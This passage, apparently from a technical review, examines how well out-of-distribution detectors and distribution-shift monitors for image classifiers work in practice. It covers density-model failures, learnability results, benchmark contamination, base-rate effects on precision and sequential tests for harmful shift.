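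The argument is strongest for a final layer on fixed features, where enough data can determine every weight. It is weaker for an ensemble of whole networks. Unlimited ID data would make the networks agree on ID inputs, but they could still disagree elsewhere, because the training data don't determine their answers there. Whether they disagree on a particular OOD input depends on their design and training. So an ensemble may still be useful, but more ID data will not necessarily make it a better detector.

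### Why a good density model can fail

A density model, which estimates p(x), seems to ask a better question. But the quantity that matters for detection is a ratio:

r(x) = p(x given OOD) / p(x)

If a share π of the inputs in use are OOD, Bayes' rule gives

P(OOD given x) = π·r(x) / (π·r(x) + 1 − π)

This probability rises with r(x), so ranking inputs by r(x) is the best possible ranking. Knowing p(x) supplies only the denominator.

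In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0, OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The ratio of OOD to ID density is then exp(2x − 2). An accurate density model gives a score of x²/2 plus a constant, while a badly wrong model centred on −10 gives (x + 10)²/2 plus the same constant.

| Input x | Accurate model's score | Wrong model's score | Ratio r(x) |
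|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 32 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 72 | 7.4 |

The accurate model gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is about 3,000 times more suspicious by the ratio. The wrong model ranks all three inputs correctly. Its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible for these two distributions, compared with 0.855 for the accurate model. Moving the wrong model's centre further and further left worsens its fit to the ID data without making the ranking worse.

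But the wrong model works only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If they had a mean of −2 instead, its AUROC would be 0.079, and the accurate model's would still be 0.855. If both sides were equally likely, the accurate model's ranking would be the best one available. A developer who knows nothing about the OOD inputs therefore has good reason to prefer an accurate model. Still, the example shows that fitting the ID data better does not always improve detection.

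Density also depends on how the developer records the data. Suppose an image's brightness is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness looks more anomalous than another. If the developer records the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes 5 for an image with brightness 0.1 and 0.56 for one with brightness 0.9. The dark image now has nine times the density of the bright one, though the images are the same. The ratio r(x) avoids this problem because squaring the brightness multiplies both densities in the ratio by the same factor.

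Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues had found this failure on real images in 2018. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, they trained three kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle photographs. All three assigned higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to images like those they were trained on. A detector that flagged low likelihood would therefore have rated the house numbers as especially normal. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that this is particularly common when the new images are simpler than the training images.

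One explanation is that an input can have a high likelihood without being typical of the ID data. Consider a normal distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, as many as there are in a CIFAR-10 image, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest where every number is zero, but a random sample almost always lies about 55 units (√3,072) from that point. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed checking whether likelihoods are typical of ID data rather than simply high. Their test detected the OOD images in several of the cases where plain likelihood had failed.

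Li and colleagues reply that typicality depends on what the developer measures. The all-zero point is extremely unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its 3,072 numbers, since that average is close to zero for nearly every sample. Testing for typicality therefore still requires someone to decide which differences matter.

Newer generative models still have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and found that it detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The method flags images that the model reconstructs poorly, but the model could often rebuild texture images accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

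### What theory allows

Li and colleagues' argument applies to particular families of detector. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied whether any algorithm that trains only on ID data could succeed. They start from a list of situations, each pairing an ID distribution with an OOD distribution. They call detection learnable for that list if a single algorithm, given enough ID examples, gets as close as desired in every situation to the lowest error its type of model can achieve there. The error includes wrong labels on ID inputs as well as misses and false alarms.

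Detection is not learnable if the detector must handle every possible situation. One obstacle is overlap, where the same input can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar distribution. For example, a smeared camera image of a road sign can look identical to one of a shop logo. The detector should accept the image if smeared signs are more common on the road, and flag it if smeared logos are. Training images of signs don't show how common the logos are, so the algorithm can't determine which decision is better.

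Detection can fail even when ID and OOD inputs don't overlap. A training set covers only some of the possible ID inputs, and the gaps between them could contain either more ID inputs or OOD ones. Fang and colleagues prove that detection can fail in this case for model types with limited flexibility, even though the same limit normally makes ordinary classification learnable. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends these impossibility results from error rates to AUROC, so giving up a fixed threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

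They also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

- If only finitely many ID distributions are possible and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when one detector can handle all the OOD distributions that might accompany a given ID distribution. It must have close to the lowest possible error on each of them and on the ID inputs.
- If ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the model is a standard neural network, a large enough network can learn detection exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite.
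- If ID and OOD inputs are always at least some fixed distance apart, detection is learnable with a suitable model. Under further conditions, the nearest-neighbour method succeeds as the training set grows.

Learnability under the second condition may be of no practical use, because it guarantees only eventual success and the number of possible digital images, though finite, is enormous. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows more than 10^7,000 different images.

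*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes a procedure that accepts an input only if it could not be OOD in any situation consistent with the training data. If the gap between ID and OOD inputs is known to be at least τ, the procedure accepts inputs within τ of some training example. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the ID region.

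Garov and Chaudhuri relaxed Fang and colleagues' definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed may vary from one situation to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions was not enough to make detection learnable, which disproved one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures. Detection does become learnable if there is no overlap and either the ID or the OOD density changes gradually, within known limits. They suggest that detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have such properties.

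These results fit the experiment with dogs. A dog and a cat may be far apart as images, but the three-class network mapped them to nearly the same features, so the difference between the images doesn't help a detector that measures distance between features. The theory implies that a detector's success depends on facts about the OOD inputs that ID data alone cannot confirm, but not that detectors usually fail.

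### How much wider training helps

A network that has learned about more of the world should have more features that can distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues accept this and say pretraining on many classes is useful. They compared 54 models and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy generally detected OOD images better.

Part of the improvement came from models having already seen the supposedly unfamiliar classes during pretraining. Detection on ImageNet-OOD rose sharply for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD photographs come. Developers can benefit from such pretraining, but only if the data covers the kinds of inputs the system later receives.

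Scale alone closed the gap slowly. Even with features from the largest DINOv2 model and training on both ID and OOD examples, the oracle had an AUROC below 95% on ImageNet-OOD, meaning it ranked more than one in 20 pairs of ID and OOD images in the wrong order. The best ordinary detector did worse. Wide pretraining is therefore a good way to supply missing features, but it only partly solves the problem of choosing among them.

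Developers can also train a detector on examples of the shifts they expect, such as fog, mud on the lens and foreign signs for a vehicle manufacturer. This addresses the complaint that the model has never learned the difference between ID and OOD. In Fang and colleagues' terms, it shortens the list of situations that one detector has to handle. As with the "other" class described earlier, the examples have to resemble future OOD inputs. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can collect such examples for driving, where each surprise may be different. The approach is much more promising for a factory camera that fails in a few known ways.

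### Guarantees for a whole test set

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) studies a different task, in which the learner receives labelled training examples and a sample of unlabelled inputs from the distribution where it will be deployed. It can either return a classifier or reject the new data altogether. With high probability, any classifier it returns has an error below a chosen limit on the new distribution, and it does return one if the new inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs.

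For simple classifiers that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, the method compares averages and similar statistics of the two samples. It also estimates how many new inputs fall where classifiers that fit the training data would disagree. If few do, the choice between those classifiers hardly matters, so the error must be low.

Li and colleagues' objection largely does not apply here, because the learner does not have to decide whether an input came from a different distribution. It may accept a shifted test set as long as the classifier still works on it. The unlabelled sample also provides information that an ordinary OOD detector lacks.

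The guarantee applies only if the same unknown rule gives the correct labels in both places, so it does not cover concept drift or a foreign sign that belongs to none of the classes. It also limits only the average error. With a limit of 5%, a classifier could mislabel 500 of 10,000 road images, and all 500 could show the same rare sign.

A related approach, PQ learning, rejects individual inputs. With a limit of 5%, it may reject at most 5% of inputs from the training distribution, and at most 5% of the new inputs may be both accepted and mislabelled. There is no limit on how many new inputs it rejects, so it could reject nearly all of them if they differ greatly from the training data.

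*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, an efficient method for rejecting whole sets of inputs gives an efficient method for rejecting single inputs, and vice versa, although rejecting single inputs sounds much harder. The proof starts from a whole-set test that has rejected m new inputs. Because that test can tell m training inputs from m new ones, it must contain at least a faint signal, of about 1/m, for telling a single training input from a single new one. The algorithm combines many such signals to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions where new inputs are far more common than training inputs.

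The equivalence also implies that, without assumptions about the training distribution, efficient learning is at least as hard as a long-standing open problem, even for classifiers with a flat boundary. Klivans and colleagues overcame this difficulty for flat boundaries by letting the learner request the correct labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

The efficient methods also apply only to networks much simpler than those that recognize road signs. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends the whole-set guarantee to networks with a single hidden layer, under conditions on the training distribution. Even with a method for deeper networks, a car would have to collect a sample of the new inputs before using it, and the car may need to act on the first unfamiliar sign.

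## What benchmark scores say about use in the field

Researchers choose the OOD images they use to test detectors. The score depends on those images and on the classifier behind the detector, and both are likely to be different at a buyer's site. The usual scores also don't account for how rare OOD inputs are in use, which largely determines how many of the alarms are real.

### How a standard benchmark works

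Zhang and colleagues provide four benchmarks for image classifiers in OpenOOD v1.5. The largest uses ImageNet-1K, the usual 1,000-class version of ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. Its test images fall into four groups:

- ID images: 45,000 photographs of the 1,000 classes, none of them used in training.
- Near-OOD images: 49,000 photographs from a collection called SSB-hard and 5,879 from one called NINCO, all meant to show other classes.
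- Far-OOD images: plants from the iNaturalist website, close-ups of textures, and a broad photograph collection called OpenImage-O.
- Covariate-shifted ID images: the known classes with 15 kinds of image damage, in other visual styles, or in newly collected photographs.

The standard test leaves out the last group. For CIFAR-10, the researchers call an OOD set "near" if it shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does, and "far" if it shows digits, textures or scenes. ImageNet is too varied to divide this way, so they grouped its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore score lower on ImageNet's near sets than on its far sets partly because of how the groups were defined. In the 2022 version of the benchmark, Yang and colleagues kept iNaturalist and OpenImage-O out of the far group.

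The table gives the AUROC of four detectors. ASH, like SCALE, reshapes the features before computing a score.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet-1K, far | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.907 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.760 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.906 | 0.902 | 0.711 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.887 | 0.927 | 0.721 |
| ASH | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.957 | 0.782 |

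These detectors score lower on near sets than on far ones, by 2 to 5 percentage points with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and by 9 to 21 with ImageNet. With ImageNet, ASH beats the simple softmax score by more than 10 points on far sets but by only 2 on near ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far sets. ASH is the best of the four detectors on ImageNet but the worst on CIFAR-10, so the ranking also depends on the ID data.

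Scores fall again when the test includes the shifted ID images. The benchmark counts these as ID, so a detector loses points for flagging them. The softmax score's AUROC on ImageNet drops from 0.852 to 0.723 for far images and from 0.760 to 0.608 for near ones. Most detectors lose more than 10% on near images.

The classifier's accuracy also falls in this setting, from 76.18% to 54.35%, so many alarms on shifted images would be useful warnings of a wrong prediction.

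### The same detector on another classifier

Krumpl and colleagues tested whether detector rankings hold when only the training changes, using 56 networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. Some networks were trained on distorted or blended pictures, some on images altered to fool them (adversarial training), some first without labels, and others with newer recipes designed to raise accuracy. The researchers ran 21 detectors on every network against eight OOD sets, from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images, and retuned the detectors' settings for each network.

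Averaged over all detectors, AUROC rose with classifier accuracy only up to 76.19%, the level of the standard recipe, although many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also gives better detection. Above that level, AUROC fell slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 in the lower range and −0.08 in the upper one, which is so close to zero that a buyer can infer almost nothing about detection from extra accuracy in that range. The lower range consists mainly of adversarially trained networks, so the rise may be due more to that training than to accuracy itself.

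This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' comparison of 54 models, in which the more accurate ones generally detected OOD images better. But those models also differed in architecture and pretraining data, either of which could have improved both accuracy and detection.

SCALE and ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values, had their highest or nearly highest scores on the standard network. Newer recipes change the feature values that these methods adjust, and the methods' scores often dropped under those recipes. SCALE had the top average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM was steadier, scoring 1.74% lower on average than it did on the standard network.

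The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC across all the tests. The particular pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. A leaderboard that tests every detector on one standard network can't show the effect of this pairing.

Changing the ID data can matter even more. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested seven detectors based on vision-language models such as CLIP on 17 ID datasets. The Mahalanobis score's FPR@95 was 0.2% when the ID data were handwritten digits and 96.6% when they were ImageNet photographs. Every detector missed more than 80% of OOD inputs on at least one dataset. In 7 of 13 comparisons, replacing only the vision-language model changed which of five detectors was best.

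They attribute many of these reversals to what each score measures. The maximum logit measures how well the best class name fits the image, while maximum concept matching measures how far that name stands out from the rest. With bird species as the ID data, fit alone nearly separated ID from OOD images, and the maximum logit missed 2% of OOD images while concept matching missed 23%. On ImageNet, how far the best name stood out mattered more, and the maximum logit missed 72.7% while concept matching missed 60.0%.

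To fix this, De la Jara and colleagues compute both quantities alongside the original score and use whichever of the three makes the input look most anomalous. This cut the gap between the best and worst of five detectors from 29.9 percentage points to 3.3. They developed the method on smaller versions of the same tests, so the gain could be smaller at a new site.

### Familiar objects in the OOD test sets

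Some supposedly OOD test images show objects from classes the classifier was trained on. *In or Out?* examined 400 random images from each of eleven common OOD test sets for ImageNet. It found such objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% of those from Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi. The share was 41.6% for SSB-hard, 25.6% for the texture images, 4.9% for OpenImage-O and 2.5% for iNaturalist.

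Some of these errors come from overlapping class names, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Others occur because an image happens to contain an ImageNet object, such as a texture image labelled "striped" that shows a zebra. A good classifier may recognise the zebra with high confidence, which the benchmark records as a miss, while a weaker classifier's low confidence on the same image is scored as correct.

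If 41.6% of the images in an OOD test set actually show ID objects, a perfect detector set to accept 95% of ID images, as is usual, would accept about 40% of the set and be scored as missing that share, even though it missed no OOD images. OpenOOD v1.5 still uses 980 of SSB-hard's 1,000 classes as half of its near-OOD test for ImageNet, so its near-OOD scores probably understate how well detectors work.

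Removing the ID objects lowered the measured miss rates and widened the differences between detectors. On Species, the gain was 25.6% for the softmax score and 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species were images that contained ID objects.

The researchers built NINCO to avoid these errors. They checked all 5,879 images themselves and sorted them into 64 classes. Other clean, hand-checked sets have followed. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes ImageNet-OOD, which Li and colleagues used in their experiments, as a human-verified set of 31,807 images in 637 classes.

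NINCO also shows which kinds of image a detector misses. The detector with the best average still missed 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often labelled as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which were confused with bagels. An average over 64 classes hides such gaps, and an average over different unfamiliar road signs would hide them too.

Detectors can also fail on very simple images. On one modern network, the Mahalanobis and ViM scores accepted every solid black, white or grey image as normal, although the plain softmax score flagged them all. A broken or covered camera could easily produce such images.

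Not every benchmark has contamination problems. *Decodable but Not Detectable* reports a check for the leaked classes mentioned earlier, which correctly cleared 23 of 24 pairs of standard ID and OOD image sets. These were mostly small-image sets such as CIFAR and house numbers, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about ImageNet.

### How many alarms are real

Even a perfectly clean benchmark has a far higher proportion of OOD inputs than most systems would receive. Suppose a car's sign reader processes a million camera frames a day, or about nine hours of driving at 30 frames a second, and 1 frame in 10,000 is OOD. Suppose also that its detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 60%, slightly better than the average for softmax on ImageNet reported earlier.

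| | Frames | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| ID | 999,900 | 49,995 | 949,905 |

Only 40 of the 50,035 alarms are real, or about 1 in 1,250. The driver would get a false alarm roughly every two-thirds of a second, and the detector would still miss most of the OOD frames.

The share of alarms that are real is the detector's precision. If π is the share of inputs that are OOD, m the miss rate and a the false-alarm rate, then

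precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a)

The same detector would have a precision of 91% on OpenOOD's ImageNet test, which has 45,000 ID images and 54,879 near-OOD images. AUROC, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on π, so none of them reflects the difference in precision.

This problem is older than modern OOD detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it in intrusion detection to a 2000 paper by Stefan Axelsson, and argues that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be. In the example above, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, for half the alarms to be real while the detector still caught 40 OOD frames.

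A detector's precision on one dataset can be a poor guide to its precision on another. In *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), a detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where at least 82% of the items were real cases. On a third dataset, where 10.5% were real cases, its precision was 18.3%. The formula predicted 17.7%, but that calculation used the third dataset's own detection rate, which a developer would not know in advance.

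The base rate can also change which detector is the better choice. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble for spotting AI-generated images with a single detector. If 1% of images are AI-generated, the ensemble's precision is 13% and the single detector's is 57%, because the ensemble raises false alarms 9.4 times as often.

### Changing the threshold

The benefit of a different threshold depends on how the ID and OOD scores overlap. The next table assumes that these scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that a 5% false-alarm rate gives a 60% miss rate, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.84.

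| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | OOD frames caught | OOD frames missed | Alarms per real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200,000 | 71 | 29 | 2,800 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 40 | 60 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 17 | 83 | 570 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 4 | 96 | 220 |

Loosening the threshold from 5% to 20% catches 31 more OOD frames and adds 150,000 false alarms. Tightening it makes each alarm more likely to be real, but even at 0.1%, only about 1 alarm in 220 is real, and the detector misses nearly all OOD frames.

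*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of failures by software agents, recommends choosing the threshold from the number of alerts that a team can handle. Precision was at least 97% on its test data, where 87% of runs failed, but the paper's main detector would have a precision of 6% if only 1% of runs failed. The advice is sensible, but a detector with a threshold set this way can catch very few anomalies. In the sign example, a team that could review 200 alarms a day would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02%, and the detector would then catch about 2 of the 100 OOD frames.

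### Pooling alarms over consecutive frames

A video system can wait for several suspicious frames before it raises an alarm. Suppose the 100 OOD frames show ten unfamiliar signs, each visible for ten frames. The system divides the video into 100,000 blocks of ten frames and raises an alarm if at least four frames in a block exceed the original 5% threshold.

If errors in different frames are independent, an ID block has a 0.1% chance of causing an alarm and an OOD block has a 62% chance. The system then raises about 103 false alarms a day and catches about six of the ten signs. About 1 alarm in 18 is real, and the miss rate falls from 60% to 38%. No change of threshold in the table above reduced both false alarms and misses.

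But consecutive frames look much alike, so the detector's errors on them are unlikely to be independent. In the extreme case, the detector gives all ten frames in a block the same answer, and pooling only combines ten repeated alarms into one. The system then raises 5,000 false alarms and catches four of the ten signs, so the miss rate is still 60% and only 1 alarm in 1,250 is real. A real system will fall between this case and full independence. A rare sign that always looks suspicious will cause a false alarm however many frames the system pools.

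Waiting for ten frames also takes a third of a second at 30 frames a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time.

### What a buyer would have to test

A buyer should test the detector on the exact classifier that will run at the site. De la Jara and colleagues advise repeating the test whenever the in-distribution data or the underlying model changes. Given Krumpl and colleagues' results, a software update that retrains the classifier for higher accuracy would also be a good reason to repeat it.

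The threshold should be set on ordinary inputs recorded at the site, including the usual share of images taken at night, in rain or through a dirty lens. Suppose a supplier sets the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on clear-day images, but a tenth of the site's frames are foggy and the detector flags half of those. The overall rate is then 9.5%. The buyer also has to decide in advance whether an alarm on a correctly labelled sign in fog counts as an error.

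Measuring misses is harder because ordinary footage contains so few OOD inputs. In the sign example, only 60 of the 950,000 accepted frames are misses, so a random check of 10,000 accepted frames would probably find none. The buyer therefore has to stage OOD inputs, such as foreign signs, shop logos and a covered lens. The buyer also has to check by hand that inputs meant to test for new classes don't contain known ones. The miss rate for each kind of input is more useful than the average. A small test can't rule out a rare but serious miss, and any test leaves out the kinds of input that nobody thought to stage.

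The buyer should also run the whole system, including any pooling of frames, on continuous footage and record how long each alarm takes to appear. A trial in which the system logs alarms without acting on them is an easy way to measure the false-alarm rate. When real OOD inputs are as rare as 1 in 10,000, nearly every alarm is false, so counting alarms gives an estimate of the rate without labelling any images.

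## Detecting a change across many inputs over time

A detector that is nearly useless on single images can still show that the images as a whole have changed. Suppose the detector in a sign-reading system flags 5% of normal images. In a random sample of 1,000 normal images, it would flag about 50, and the count would seldom differ from 50 by more than 14. If it flags 90 in a sample of the same size one day, the images have almost certainly changed, although the count doesn't show which of the 90 are abnormal.

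Monitoring a stream means comparing a batch of recent inputs with a reference sample. This comparison can detect changes too faint to show in a single image, such as the gradual clouding of a camera lens. But it needs many inputs, so it suits decisions that can wait, such as whether to retrain a model, check it against fresh labels or take it out of use.

### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test assumes that both samples came from the same distribution and computes the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. This probability is the p-value, and the test raises an alarm when it falls below a chosen level, often 5%.

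The simplest approach tests each feature separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distribution in the reference data and in the new data. If 30% of the reference images but 55% of the new ones have a brightness below 0.4, the gap at that point is 0.25. With 200 images in each sample, a gap above about 0.14 is significant at the 5% level.

Testing 512 features separately creates 512 chances for a false alarm. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) therefore combined this test with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of features. In the example, the gap in at least one feature then has to exceed about 0.22, so the test misses some changes it would have found if it had checked only one feature.

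Testing features one at a time also misses changes in how they relate to each other. Suppose a car records whether it is dark (1) or light (−1) and whether the headlights are on (1) or off (−1). Half the reference images are dark, and the headlights are on in exactly those images. After a wiring fault, the headlights come on only in daylight. Half the images are still dark and half still have headlights on, so neither feature's own distribution has changed.

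**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares whole inputs instead. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives the common Gaussian choice, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones. With x and x′ drawn from the reference distribution and y and y′ from the new one,

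MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

MMD² is the average similarity within the reference group plus the average similarity within the new group, minus twice the average similarity between the groups. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. In the headlight example, the reference inputs are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Two random draws from these are identical half the time, with similarity 1, and opposite half the time, with similarity exp(−4) = 0.018, so the average is 0.509. The average within the new group is the same. Every reference input differs from every new input in exactly one feature, so the similarity between the groups is exp(−2) = 0.135. MMD² is therefore 0.509 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.135 = 0.75.

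*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) notes that MMD with a suitable kernel responds to any difference between the joint distributions. This assumes unlimited data, and *MAGDiff* (2023) warns that MMD does not always do better than the one-feature tests on samples of realistic size.

A developer can judge whether an MMD value is large by comparing it with values from shuffled data. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) pooled 200 reference and 200 new images, then 999 times split the pool at random into two groups of 200 and recomputed the value. If no shuffle gives a value as large as the original, the p-value is 1/1,000.

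### Why daily tests raise false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If a hospital runs an independent test every day for 30 days and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) calls this a trap, because a fixed-sample test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise an alarm even if the model is stable.

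False alarms also accumulate when each test reuses all the data so far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated streams whose average never changed and computed a standard lower bound on that average, allowing a 10% chance of error. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked the bound once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of streams with at least one false alarm soon passed 10%.

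Dividing the 5% among 30 tests works for one month, but most deployments have no fixed end. A developer can instead give each day a shrinking share of the 5%, for example 3% on the first day and 0.003% on the thirtieth. The shares never add up to more than 5%, but after a month only very strong evidence triggers an alarm. The correction is also stricter than necessary when the tests overlap, because it does not account for the data they share.

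### Tests that allow continuous checking

Sequential tests control the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. One way to build them is with imaginary bets. Suppose a developer will tolerate an error rate of up to 10%. The monitor starts with 1 unit of money, which doubles each time a correct label shows that the model was wrong and shrinks by a ninth each time the model was right.

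If the error rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the error rate is lower, the bet loses money on average. A gambler who starts with 1 unit and never has favourable odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If the alarm is set to go off at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the model's whole life, even if someone checks after every label.

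If the error rate rises to 20%, the money grows by about 4.5% per label on a typical path, and the alarm comes after about 70 labels. The size of the bets affects this delay but not the guarantee. Practical versions adjust the bets as data arrive, because nobody knows the new error rate in advance.

### Testing for harm when labels arrive

A test can be right that the inputs have changed and still waste everyone's time. Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed sequential tests for **harmful shift**, a change that raises the model's loss by more than a stated tolerance. Their method works as follows:

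1. The developer chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance.
2. A labelled sample from before deployment gives an upper bound on the model's original average loss.
3. As labels arrive in use, the monitor updates a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. This bound is valid at all times at once.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

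The chance of ever raising an alarm when no harmful shift has occurred is at most a chosen δ. The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including concept drift and gradual change. It requires independent losses and correct labels, though the labels may arrive late.

Assuming independence is a serious restriction for video, where consecutive frames share the same errors. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes a related weakness in monitors of forecasting models that adapt during use. When forecast errors depend on each other, the monitor's scores can too, and the adaptation can strengthen that dependence.

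Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and fed it distorted ones in batches of 50, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Blur and a zigzag line across the image did not consistently trigger an alarm. Moving the digit sideways did, although a person would hardly notice the change. They also tested a model on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of added fog. The model returned a set of possible labels meant to include the right one at least 90% of the time, and they counted a drop of 5 points as harmful. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. A test for any change in the images might well have raised an alarm at every level.

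### Why unlabelled inputs do not reveal accuracy

Labels are often expensive or slow to obtain, but estimating the model's accuracy without them requires an assumption about the shift. Accuracy depends on both P(x) and P(y given x), and unlabelled inputs provide information only about P(x).

In the country that lowered its town speed limit from 50 to 30, a sign reader might have had an overall accuracy of 95% before the change. If a fifth of its images show the sign at the edge of a town, and it labelled all of those correctly before the change, its accuracy falls to 75%. Any method that uses only the images, features and confidence scores gives the same accuracy estimate before and after.

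If the developer assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but P(y given x) stays fixed, they can estimate the new accuracy. A reader that is right on 98% of clear images and 70% of foggy ones has an accuracy of 95.2% when 10% of images are foggy. If the foggy share rises to 40%, the estimate is 0.6 × 98% + 0.4 × 70% = 86.8%. This works only if the new fog resembles the fog in the labelled data, because the developer has no measured error rate for fog thicker than any they have tested.

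Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence or from disagreement between models. They rely on a stable link between that signal and the errors. Badea and colleagues point out that a shift can change either one without changing the other.

### Testing for harm without labels

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they separate most high-error inputs from low-error ones. The researchers use labelled data from before deployment to choose a threshold for predicted error, such that no more than 20% of the inputs above it have low error. A sequential test then tracks the share of inputs above the threshold to check whether high-error inputs have become more common.

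The false-alarm guarantee assumes that inputs the second model flags but the first handles well do not become more common after deployment. If the second model has learned to flag fog, and the car starts to encounter many large, easily read signs in light fog, the flagged share rises even though the change is harmless. Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption in their own experiments and found that it held in only about half the shifts. In the rest, the increase was often below 1 percentage point, so a small extra tolerance would have covered many of them. However, a developer without labels can't know how much tolerance to allow.

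The assumption also doesn't ensure that the test detects harm. If errors rise on inputs that the second model classifies as safe, as with the new speed limit, the test may not raise an alarm.

The largest evaluation on natural shifts used US census data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a separate model for each state and Puerto Rico to predict from 2014 data whether a person earned over $50,000. They then applied each model to the other places over five years. Their test caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and only 1.9% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test caught 1% when simply given the predicted errors. The 48% may understate the method's practical value, because the evaluation counted any increase in error, however small, as harmful.

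They also compared their test with Detectron, which trains another classifier to match the original on familiar data while disagreeing with it on new data. On health survey records, Detectron caught 98% of harmful shifts in the largest batches, but 60% of its alarms were false. The new test caught 74% of the shifts, and 4% of its alarms were false. A hospital might prefer the new test if it has to investigate every alarm, or Detectron if it can check a model with little effort.

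The results also depend on which failures the labelled data contain. In an experiment with celebrity photographs, the first model did poorly on photographs of blond men, and the shift made these more common. The second model was trained on a separate part of the same collection, which presumably included blond men, so it could learn to predict errors on them. Predicting errors on a group missing from that data would be harder.

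### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled inputs

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of correct labels to remove the need for that assumption. A helper model labels all the inputs. The estimated error rate is

true error on labelled inputs + η · (apparent error on unlabelled inputs − apparent error on labelled inputs)

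where "apparent" means judged by the helper's labels, and η sets how much weight the helper gets.

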